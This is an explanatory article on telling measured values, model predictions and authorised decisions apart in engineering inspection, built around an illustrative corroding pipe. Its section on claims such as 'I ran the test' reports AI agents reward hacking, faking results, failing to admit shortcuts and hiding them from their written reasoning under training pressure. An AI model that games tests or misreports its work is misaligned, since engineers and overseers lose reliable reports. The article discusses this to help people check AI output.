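# Distinguishing AI Model Outputs from Verified Measurements and Authorised Decisions in Engineering

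## What counts as a measurement, a model output and an authorised decision

Engineers use instrument readings, design code limits and computer model forecasts to decide whether to keep a pipe, a bridge or a pressure vessel in service. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now combine all of these in one reply, often with a recommendation. Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for the part that counts as measurement. The authority to decide comes from law and delegation, and evidence alone does not create it.

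An illustrative example, invented for the purpose, shows the mixture. An inspector holds an ultrasonic gauge against a steel pipe and obtains a wall thickness of 8.0 mm, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.3 mm. "Expanded" means that the inspector has taken the standard uncertainty, a figure comparable to a standard deviation and here 0.15 mm, and multiplied it by a coverage factor of 2. The resulting interval, 7.7 to 8.3 mm, should contain the true thickness about 95 times in 100. A calculation under the design code requires at least 6.0 mm. An AI system predicts that corrosion will remove 0.20 mm a year, with a stated standard uncertainty of 0.06 mm a year, and recommends the next inspection in 5 years. The recommendation is half of the predicted remaining life:

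(8.0 mm − 6.0 mm) ÷ 0.20 mm a year = 10 years

These figures may appear on the same screen, but they differ in kind. The 8.0 mm was measured by physical contact with this pipe. The 6.0 mm comes from applying a rule to design data, and would be the same if the wall were only 3 mm thick. The 0.20 mm a year is a predicted rate for metal that has not corroded yet. "Inspect in 5 years" is a proposed action, which nobody can check with a gauge.

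### The terms of metrology

The standard reference for these terms is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). In the third edition, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as "experimentally obtaining" at least one value that it is reasonable to assign to a quantity, such as a length. According to a note, this presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a measurement procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that works to that procedure under the stated conditions. A reading from an unchecked gauge pressed against flaking paint does not meet those conditions.

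Measurement in this sense excludes nominal properties, which have no size, such as whether corrosion is pitting or uniform. An AI system that labels a photograph "pitting" has classified the corrosion, not measured it, however accurate the label. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, keeps the existing definition of measurement and adds a chapter on nominal properties, where the corresponding activity is called "examination".

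A measurement result includes its uncertainty. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.26 measurement uncertainty* defines this as a "non-negative parameter characterizing the dispersion" of the values attributed to the measurand (the quantity someone set out to measure), based on the information used. The uncertainty covers systematic effects as well as scatter. A webinar in July 2025 discussed a proposed replacement definition, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Two thirds of the about 450 people who answered a poll favoured it, but half also wanted more justification, and the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that the working group kept the old definition in the draft. Under either definition, the AI system's 0.06 mm a year describes how far a prediction may miss. It has the form of a standard uncertainty, but it is not a measurement uncertainty because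 nobody obtained it by measuring the quantity in question.

Calibration has two steps, according to the VIM wording reproduced in IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022). The first establishes the relation between the values of measurement standards and the instrument's indications (what it displays), with the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn an indication into a measurement result. To calibrate a thickness gauge, for example, a technician measures blocks of known thickness, notes how far each reading differs from the known value, and corrects later readings accordingly. Changing a setting until the display shows the right number is adjustment, which is separate from calibration. An adjusted system usually needs a new calibration, according to JCGM's *[VIM3] 3.11 adjustment of a measuring system*.

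JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines metrological traceability as the property by which a measurement result relates to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. The full term is worth using because engineers also use "traceability" alone for the history of a document, a sample or a batch of steel. *Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for digital data. Provenance is the history of a piece of data, and a good record of it can support a claim of metrological traceability but does not amount to one.

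Only measurement results can be metrologically traceable. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) sets out the position of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that instruments, laboratories and calibration reports are not traceable, and that sending a gauge to NIST for calibration is not enough to make its readings traceable. Whoever provides the result must document the measuring system and the chain of calibrations, and whoever uses the result must judge whether the claim of traceability holds. As JCGM notes, even a valid claim does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake.

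### From the gauge to the metre

The chain behind the illustrative 8.0 mm begins with a calculation inside the gauge. The probe sends a pulse of ultrasound into the steel, the far surface reflects it, and the electronics time the echo. If sound travels at speed *c* and the round trip takes time *t*, the thickness is

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

Sound typically travels through mild steel at 5,900 metres per second, so the echo from the far side of an 8.0 mm wall returns after about 2.7 millionths of a second. The operator supplies the speed used to calculate the thickness, and a setting 1 per cent too high makes the wall look 0.08 mm thicker than it is.

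Someone therefore has to establish the speed from a thickness known by other means. Yadav, Yadav and Dubey (2022), in *Metrological Investigation and Calibration of Reference Standard Block for Ultrasonic Non-Destructive Testing*, did so at India's National Physical Laboratory for a steel block of the type that inspectors use to check ultrasonic equipment. They measured its thickness 20 times each with a calliper, a screw gauge and a digital height gauge, and obtained averages of 25.09, 25.05 and 24.99 mm. The calliper readings had a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, but their average differed from the height gauge's by 0.10 mm, so close agreement among repeated readings did not show that they were accurate. The team preferred the height gauge, partly because the other two depend heavily on the operator's skill. They then entered a trial speed into the ultrasonic instrument and corrected it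 by the ratio of the independently measured thickness to the displayed one. The expanded uncertainty was 0.068 mm for the thickness and 6.7 metres per second for the speed.

A laboratory can check a height gauge with gauge blocks, small bars of steel, ceramic or tungsten carbide with flat, parallel end faces. RISE, Sweden's national laboratory for length, describes the blocks in *Calibration of gauge blocks at The National Laboratory* as the universal means of transferring the definition of the metre to a solid standard. NPL, its British counterpart, calibrates blocks of up to 100 mm by interferometry with an expanded uncertainty of 20 to 29 nanometres, according to its *Gauge blocks and length bars*.

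Laboratories measure short lengths by counting wavelengths of laser light, as NPL's *metre (m)* explains. This method is called interferometry. Timing a pulse of light works well for the distance to the moon, but light crosses a metre in about 3 nanoseconds, which ordinary electronics cannot divide finely enough. The *Mise en pratique for the definition of the metre in the SI* (2019), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the procedure. An instrument splits a beam, sends one part along a reference path and the other along the length being measured, and recombines them. The combined light goes through one cycle of bright and dark for every half-wavelength of extra distance, so the length is half the wavelength times the number of cycles. With red light at 633 nanometres, a 25 mm block spans about 79,000 cycles. Air slows the light by roughly 0.027 per cent, and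 a laboratory that ignored this would misjudge the block by nearly 7 micrometres, more than 300 times the uncertainty it intends to state.

The wavelength in vacuum is the speed of light divided by the laser's frequency. Laboratories stabilise that frequency by locking the laser to a transition in a molecule. INRIM's *The metre*, from Italy's metrology institute, names a helium-neon laser locked to iodine. The chain ends at the laser, which is not calibrated against another length standard, because the International System of Units fixes the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and defines the second by a frequency of the caesium atom, as BIPM's *SI unit* states. BIPM's *Mises en pratique* lists a 2026 revision of the practical instructions.

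JCGM calls such a sequence of standards and calibrations a metrological traceability chain. The uncertainty grows along the chain, from about 0.00002 mm for the gauge block to 0.068 mm for the reference block and 0.3 mm for the illustrative pipe. Nearly all the uncertainty for the pipe arises in the final measurement, because the pipe's surface is rough, the film of fluid under the probe varies and the steel may be warm.

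### Verification and validation

To decide whether the pipe is acceptable, someone has to compare even a good measurement with a requirement. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification* defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". In the illustrative case, the requirement is 6.0 mm and the evidence is the reading of 8.0 mm. Even the lower end of its interval, 7.7 mm, is above the limit. IUPAC's *verification*, an entry in the chemists' international terminology, allows evidence from alternative calculations and document reviews as well as inspection.

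JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* defines validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". In its example, a procedure ordinarily used to measure nitrogen in water may also be validated for human serum. Whether 6.0 mm is the right limit for the pipe is also a question of validation. If the plant has raised its operating pressure since an engineer did the code calculation, the comparison of 8.0 with 6.0 would still be correct, but the limit would no longer suit the pipe. Similarly, a test team may verify that an AI system meets its specification, such as a maximum average error on a set of test pipes, even though that specification is inadequate for a pipe carrying a fluid absent from the set. Anyone who calls a figure "verified" should be able to name the requirement it meets.

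### Calculations, simulations, predictions and text

A model output is anything an AI system produces, whether a number, a label, a summary or a recommendation. How much to rely on it depends on how the system produced it.

A code calculation applies a published formula. For a pipe under internal pressure, the simplest form gives the wall thickness as *t* = *pD* ÷ 2*S*, where *p* is the pressure, *D* the diameter and *S* the stress the code allows in the metal. Real codes add terms for welds, temperature and corrosion. The same inputs always give the same thickness, so any error lies in the inputs, the choice of formula or the arithmetic. A second engineer can find the error with a calculator, whether a colleague or an AI system did the original calculation.

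A physics simulation solves equations for flow, heat, stress or chemistry over a geometry that an analyst has specified. It can calculate values in places where no probe fits. But a simulation of a pipe, for example, relies on an assumed temperature, water content and surface, and only measurements can show how closely the simulated pipe matches the one in the plant.

A statistical model can predict a corrosion rate without using corrosion equations. It fits a pattern to records of other pipes, or of other stretches of the same pipe, and applies that pattern to the stretch being assessed. The illustrative rate of 0.20 mm a year is a prediction of this kind. Such predictions can be accurate on average but badly wrong for a pipe with a bend or a fluid that the records scarcely cover. The 10-year remaining life is a margin, calculated from a measurement and a code limit, divided by the predicted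 rate. It is therefore at least as uncertain as that rate, which has a stated standard uncertainty of 30 per cent of its value.

*LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large language model learns from very large collections of text to estimate the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and is then trained further for particular tasks. The model writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. This procedure does not require measuring the pipe, so a model with no other source of information could still supply a plausible wall thickness.

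Developers can give the model other sources. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. With tool use, the model writes a command for another program, such as a database query or a code calculation, and receives the result as text. The answer then rests partly on the inspection record or the calculation, which an engineer can open or rerun. The engineer still has to check that the system found the record for the right pipe and that the final sentence matches it. If both are true, the "8.0 mm" on the screen is a copy of a measurement result, and any metrological traceability comes from the original.

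### A model inside an instrument

A measurement can still depend on models. The gauge's formula, *d* = *ct* ÷ 2, is one. In ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2021), a measurement model relates the measurand to the input quantities and is the basis for both the value and its uncertainty. According to an annotation to the VIM definition, "experimentally obtaining" should be read broadly to include models and calculations based on theory. NIST's definition, as quoted by Possolo and colleagues, goes further by describing measurement as an "experimental or computational process" that estimates a property by comparison with a standard and evaluates the uncertainty of the estimate.

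Suppose a manufacturer builds a neural network into the gauge to pick out a faint echo from noise. These texts can reasonably be read as allowing the network to form part of the measurement on three conditions. The network must work on a signal taken from the wall being measured at the time of the reading. A laboratory must have calibrated the whole gauge, including the network, on blocks that cover the thicknesses and surfaces it will be used on. The stated uncertainty must include the network's errors. If the manufacturer later retrains the network, the old calibration no longer applies, and the laboratory should treat the change like an adjustment and calibrate the gauge again.

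The point is open to argument, since the annotation mentions models based on theory and a trained network relies more on data. Metrologists have only begun to work on it. The JCGM group responsible for uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and JCGM's recorded conclusions included the need for terminology that both metrologists and AI researchers recognise. Other cases are clearer. If a network estimates the thickness between two inspected points, or projects it to next year, it has no echo from that metal at that time, so its figure is a prediction rather than a measurement, although it may be excellent.

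### Truth and authority

An authorised decision is one taken and recorded by a person or body with the legal or delegated power to take it. In the United States, engineering licensure adds the duty of responsible charge, under which a licensed engineer controls the work and answers for it. Metrology already separates competence from approval. Accreditation formally recognises that a laboratory is competent, but Possolo and colleagues point out that it does not itself qualify the laboratory to approve any product, although an approving authority may consider it when deciding whether to accept the laboratory's data. Similarly, even a faultless reading of 8.0 mm for the wall does not authorise the inspector to set the inspection interval.

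Correctness and authorisation thus do not guarantee each other. The illustrative recommendation depends on the factual claim that the wall will still be at least 6.0 mm thick in 5 years. The wall has 2.0 mm to spare, so the claim holds if the wall loses no more than 0.40 mm a year on average.

| | An engineer with delegated power has approved the 5-year interval | Nobody with that power has approved it |
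|---|---|---|
| **The wall loses 0.20 mm a year, and 7.0 mm remains at the inspection** | Correct and authorised. The plant may work to the date, and the wall stays above the limit. | Correct but unauthorised. The prediction is accurate, yet a planner who enters the date in the maintenance system has no power to set it. |
| **The wall loses more than 0.40 mm a year and falls below 6.0 mm before the inspection** | Authorised but mistaken. The approval is in order, and the pipe is too thin. | Mistaken and unauthorised. The pipe is too thin, and no entitled person ever accepted the date. |

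On the day of the decision, an engineer can tell which column applies by checking for the approval. Nobody can yet know which row applies, and evidence can only make one more likely than the other. The remedies also differ. If the approval is missing, someone entitled to make the decision needs to make it, and a good outcome 5 years later does not replace that decision. A mistaken approval requires new evidence about the wall, followed by a new decision from someone with the same power.

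## Why a convincing answer is not evidence that it is right

Until the 5 years have passed, the engineer can only judge how likely the AI system's recommendation for the illustrative pipe is to be right. The reply is well written and confident in tone, gives reasons, and may include the statement "I have checked this against the code." Each of these features is evidence of correctness only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. If wrong answers are just as well written, the quality of the writing gives the engineer no reason to be more confident.

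### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with the feature

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, then gives

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a 90% chance of being right means odds of 9 to 1.

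Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the engineer starts out 90% sure the system's answer is right, which is odds of 9 to 1. If 98% of the system's right answers sound confident and 95% of its wrong ones do too, a confident answer multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03. This raises them to about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90.3%. Suppose instead that a colleague recalculates the result independently, by a method that agrees with 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the two results agree, the original odds are multiplied by 0.98 ÷ 0.05, or 19.6, which raises them to about 176 to 1, a probability of 99.4%.

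The same figures are easier to follow as counts. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| What the engineer sees | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that such an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 882 | 95 | 90.3% |
| Hedged tone | 18 | 5 | 78.3% |
| Recalculation agrees | 882 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Recalculation disagrees | 18 | 95 | 15.9% |

A confident tone and a passed recalculation each accompany 882 right answers, and they differ only in the wrong answers they accompany. Engineers can easily miss this in practice because they remember many confident answers that turned out well and may never learn how the wrong ones sounded. A hedged tone is a slightly better signal than a confident one, but it occurs in only 23 of 1,000 answers and misses 95 of the 100 errors, whereas the recalculation catches those 95.

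More features of the same kind add little evidence. Ten independent features, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.03, would together raise the probability that an answer is right from 90% to about 92%. Confident wording, tidy layout and generous detail would probably raise it less, because the same training produces all of them and they are therefore not independent.

Training is another reason to expect a low ratio for a confident tone. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts their preferences, and train the language model to score well on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) summarises research showing that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy, and that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. The ratio can even fall below 1. *Humans overrely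 on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty, so "definitely" from such a model would be a weak reason to doubt the answer.

### What readers make of tone and length

The likelihood ratio gives the weight that a feature deserves, and several experiments have measured the weight that readers actually give it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports an experiment with 301 adults in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, with an answer and an explanation from one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o), and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability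 it assigned to its own answer, which the participants did not see.

For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, and readers' estimates were higher for it 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models therefore held usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

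In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the team varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and the length. Readers were more confident when the wording was surer. They were also more confident in long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than in short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident in a bare statement of about 9 words. But readers of long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers of the bare statement.

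Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the confidence of a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, which tracked correctness. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer could make the wording depend on internal confidence, and a stated percentage would need the same connection to be useful. A reader who does not know that this connection exists cannot tell whether a model has a reason to sound sure or always sounds that way.

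These models are several generations old, but a later experiment found a similar effect from stated certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in them. The system's stated certainty accounted for about 12% of the variation in confidence that other factors left unexplained, while the correctness of its advice accounted for only 3%. Stated certainty shifted confidence by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation made no difference to confidence, so the effect of explanations is less settled than that of stated certainty.

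Trust ratings may also miss part of the effect of a confident tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to each read a model's explanation of its moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers planted an error in some of the explanations: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the tone by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely". Counting flawed and flawless explanations together, readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the model and their stated trust in it barely changed. A company that surveys its reviewers about their trust in an AI system could therefore see no change even while they were finding fewer errors.

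Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 that flawless explanations received. Those who noticed the error gave 1.99. The explanations concerned moral judgements, which are very different from engineering quantities such as wall thickness, and some readers may consider a missing step in a moral argument too obvious to state. But a contradiction is an error in either field, and about three in ten readers missed the contradictions too.

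### Explanations that help

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with material closer to engineering. It used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The experiment had five versions, with 25 people in each. The last column below shows the likelihood ratio of a reader's approval, which is the first percentage divided by the second.

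| What the reader saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

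Explanations helped these readers a little, but even the best ratio would raise a 90% chance that an answer is right to only about 93%, and most of the gain came from accepting more right answers. Readers accepted considerably fewer wrong answers only when they saw arguments on both sides. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, including the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% for the one-sided argument. Readers accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with written reasoning and 54.2% without it, so the data do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that written reasoning raises acceptance regardless of correctness.

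Explanations helped much more in an experiment described in *LLM4Trust* (2026). Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions on trust evaluation, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is plausible because an explanation can contain steps that readers can check, and checking them provides evidence. In the illustrative recommendation, for example, anyone can redo the arithmetic behind the 10-year remaining life. But the reply may also contain a fluent paragraph on why this steel should corrode at 0.20 mm a year, and an engineer without corrosion data for the pipe can only judge whether that paragraph sounds plausible.

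In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the answer judged 80.0% of cases correctly if they said they already knew the solution, and 46.7% if they said they could not solve the problem. A practising engineer knows far more about pipes than the online workers and school leavers in these experiments knew about their questions, and should catch errors that those participants would have missed. This advantage shrinks when the engineer has no independent knowledge of the answer, which is often why someone consulted the AI system.

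Statements about design codes are a common example. Samsami points out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that a language model can make a confident statement about a code provision without consulting the code, and that nothing in the output distinguishes it from a correct one. Looking up the provision shows whether the statement is correct, but takes effort. Samsami links the risk to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, which is stronger when checking is laborious.

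### "I ran the test"

Suppose the AI system adds to its recommendation, "I recalculated the minimum thickness, and the pipe meets the code." The model generated this sentence token by token, like the rest of the reply, even though it reads as a report of completed work. Engineering reports often end with such a sentence, so the model is likely to produce one whether or not a calculation took place. Its value as evidence depends on how often the system writes it when no check has been done.

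If the system did use a calculation program, the engineer can open that program's log. A written account of the model's reasoning is a poor substitute, however natural it sounds. Palod and colleagues generated answers with DeepSeek R1 and had DeepSeek V3 write the one-sided arguments in favour of those answers. Readers rated 83.0% of the arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although V3 had not produced the answers. They gave the same rating to only 56.5% of the reasoning that R1 had written while working out its answers.

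Some training also rewards work that only looks finished. Developers train AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, partly by rewarding work that passes an automatic test. An agent can learn to pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives an example from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in which an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. An engineer would then receive a picture that looked as if it came from a geometric model when no such model existed.

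How often AI models cheat on tasks varies greatly between systems. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026 that includes a test of reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates at the high end, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates are an achievement, but a company that gave an agent 1,000 tasks with similar opportunities to cheat could still expect about 8 cases of cheating at Astra's rate and 41 at Fable's.

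These tests count shortcuts, not false claims to have checked something, which could be more or less common. CyberScoop reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took shortcuts and failed to acknowledge that they were cheating. When a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

Training can make a model less likely to disclose its shortcuts. For its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while solutions that showed signs of cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run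 where training did not act directly on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

Over the course of Google's run, the model's reasoning would have looked cleaner to a reviewer while becoming less informative. We assume for simplicity that a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one. At the start of the run, all of the honest work and 11.2% of the dishonest work contained no mention of a shortcut, so finding no mention favoured honesty by a likelihood ratio of 8.9. By the end, 36.4% of the dishonest work contained no mention, and the ratio had fallen to 2.7. A reviewer who began 90% sure that the work was honest could have become 98.8% sure after finding no mention at the start of the run, but only 96.1% sure at the end.

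### When the model is more accurate than the checker

A serious objection to this argument is that current models are often more accurate than the people who check them, so it seems perverse to give their answers no weight. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, 2026), 13 language models looked for errors that researchers had planted in synthetic student solutions to truss problems, and each model found between 90.4% and 100% of them. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which has more than 57,000 items from nine fields of engineering, concludes that leading models can serve as reliable supplementary tools, though smaller ones remain unsuitable for safety-critical work. Even the old models that Steyvers and colleagues used had been right on 39% of the questions where participants changed the model's answer, while the participants' new answers were right on 33%.

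Always letting an engineer overrule an AI system can make the results worse. Suppose the system is right on 98% of a certain type of yes-or-no question, the engineer is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 questions they will disagree on 116. The system will be right in 98 of those disagreements, or 84%, and the engineer in 18. Always using the engineer's answer would therefore lower accuracy from 98% to 90%.

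The objection is correct about the answers, but it does not affect the argument about how they are phrased. The weight in this calculation comes from the 98%, which someone obtained by comparing many of the system's answers with the truth. That figure applies equally whether the system answers in one curt sentence or three assured paragraphs. The 90% at the start of this section needs a source of the same kind. If the engineer chose it because previous replies were impressive, the later arithmetic is worthless.

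Checking is still useful when a system has a good record. In the example, if the engineer disagrees with the system, the chance that the system is wrong rises from 2% to about 16%, which is ample reason to look again before anyone relies on the answer. If they agree, the chance of an error falls to about 0.2%.

The record also has to come from the same kind of task, because a single model's performance varies from one task to another. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have the same score on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The same company gives Argon a hallucination rate of 15% and Astra a rate of 54%. Engadget does not define the rate, so 54% is not necessarily the share of all answers that are wrong, but an engineer who knew only the composite score would not know about this difference. Measured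 cheating rates also vary between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios and 11% on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark.

A truss problem has one right answer, which follows from the loads and the geometry. The illustrative corrosion rate of 0.20 mm a year depends on the fluid, the steel and the history of one pipe, so excellent results on trusses give it little support. More useful evidence would be a comparison of the system's earlier predictions for similar pipes with the wall losses that inspectors later measured. The comparison would have to include enough predictions, because a short run of successes can happen by chance. If 20 predictions were all within an agreed margin, that would be encouraging, but a system that fails 14% of the time would still get 20 in a row right about one time in 20. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the 20 results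 apply to the old one.

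## Sorting statements by origin and by consequence

A record of past accuracy applies only to the kind of task it came from, and one AI reply can involve several kinds. The reply about the example pipe includes a thickness, a code limit, a predicted corrosion rate and a proposed date, and no single test covers all four. An engineer therefore has to separate the statements in the reply and decide how much checking each one needs.

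### Labelling statements by origin

The engineer begins by splitting the reply into statements that could each be true or false on their own. "With 8.0 mm of wall and corrosion of 0.20 mm a year, the pipe has 10 years left" contains three. Each statement then gets a label for how its content came about:

- measured: someone obtained the value with a suitable instrument and procedure
- copied from a named source: the value matches one in a record that the reader can open
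- calculated by a stated tool: a program or formula produced the value from known inputs
- predicted by a model: a fitted model estimated the value, whether for next year or from a photograph taken today
- generated without a source: a language model wrote the statement, and nothing outside the model yet supports it

The labels describe a statement's origin, not its quality, since a good prediction can be more accurate than a careless measurement. They matter because statements of different origins need different checks.

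Suppose the reply reads: "The wall is 8.0 mm thick and the code requires 6.0 mm. Corrosion removes 0.20 mm a year, which is normal for this steel, so the remaining life is 10 years. I have checked this against the code. Inspect again in 5 years."

| Statement | Label | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is 8.0 mm thick (expanded uncertainty 0.3 mm) | Copied from the inspection record, where it is a measured value | Open the record and confirm the pipe, the location and the date |
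| The code requires at least 6.0 mm | Calculated by the code formula | Check the design data and rerun the calculation |
| Corrosion removes 0.20 mm a year (standard uncertainty 0.06 mm a year) | Predicted by a model | Compare the model's earlier predictions with losses that inspectors later measured |
| This rate is normal for this steel | Generated without a source | Find a source or strike the statement out |
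| The remaining life is 10 years | Calculated from a predicted rate, so predicted | Redo the division, then trust the result no more than the rate |
| "I have checked this against the code" | Generated without a source | Look for the log of a calculation |
| The interval should be half the remaining life | Generated without a source, unless the reply names a rule | Look for the rule in the plant's inspection procedures |
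| Inspect again in 5 years | A proposed action, resting on the rows above | Pass it to someone entitled to decide |

A copied value keeps the label it had in its source, so copying a prediction into a report does not give it a stronger label. A calculated value takes the weakest label among its inputs, which is why the table lists the 10-year figure as predicted.

The rule about halving the remaining life does not appear in the reply. A reader can detect it only because 5 years does not follow from 10 without it. Unstated steps like this are a good reason to do the splitting on paper, at least for a consequential recommendation.

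### Assigning the labels in software

Labelling statements by hand is slow, and asking the model to label its own is a poor alternative, because it would generate the labels the same way it generates the statements. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a better method, in which engineers set the origin of each field before the system produces any output.

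The engineers wanted to turn operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Their prototype gave a language model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was well-formed JSON, a standard text format for data, but none filled in every required section. A crew reading an empty list of pending tasks could have concluded that there were none.

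The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether the input already held exactly one corresponding value. It did for times, entry numbers, and the operator's severity rating and description, but not for an event's type or whether a fault was still active at the end of the shift. The exercise took hours, and over half the fields needed only copying. A registry now marks each field either "deterministic", meaning software copies it and the model may not write it, or "llm_required", meaning the model has to interpret something.

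The registry determined how the rest of the system works. Software copies the deterministic fields. The model answers narrow questions about individual log entries, and each answer includes the entry's number. Software then merges the answers into the copied record. If the model returns a severity that differs from the operator's, the system keeps the operator's value and logs the discrepancy. Finally, the model links each conclusion to source entries, a step that Microsoft calls the newest and least tested.

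The first version of this design filled all the required sections in 47% of summaries. The incomplete summaries all came from logs in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, so the software had nothing to copy and left sections blank. The engineers made the software write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share of complete summaries rose to 73% and then to 100%.

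These percentages come from 15 synthetic logs and measure whether sections were present. Microsoft gives no accuracy figure for the fields the model interpreted, which are the ones an engineer would worry about. Faithful copying also preserves an operator's mistakes. The method is still worth adopting because it takes little effort and the label follows from the route the data took. For the illustrative pipe, a registry would mark the thickness as copied from the inspection database and the corrosion rate as the model's. It would need a third category for the minimum thickness, which a calculation program should supply.

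### How labels go wrong

Labels tend to disappear when data moves between systems. Suppose the illustrative plant keeps its readings in a database column headed "thickness, mm", and the AI system adds next year's predicted value, 7.8 mm, so that a chart can show the trend. Anyone who later calculates a corrosion rate from that column will get 0.20 mm a year, the same as the predicted rate. This match does not confirm the prediction, because the 7.8 mm was calculated from the predicted rate. A second column for each value's origin would prevent the mistake.

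Filled gaps cause a similar problem. When a sensor drops out, analysis software often fills the gap with an average or a straight line between neighbouring readings, a practice called imputation. The filled series cannot show a temperature spike that occurred during the outage, and it makes the data look more precise than they are. If a sensor gives 100 independent readings and software fills 100 gaps with their average, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. The doubled count shrinks the standard error of the average by another 1.4, so the calculated standard error is half what the real readings support.

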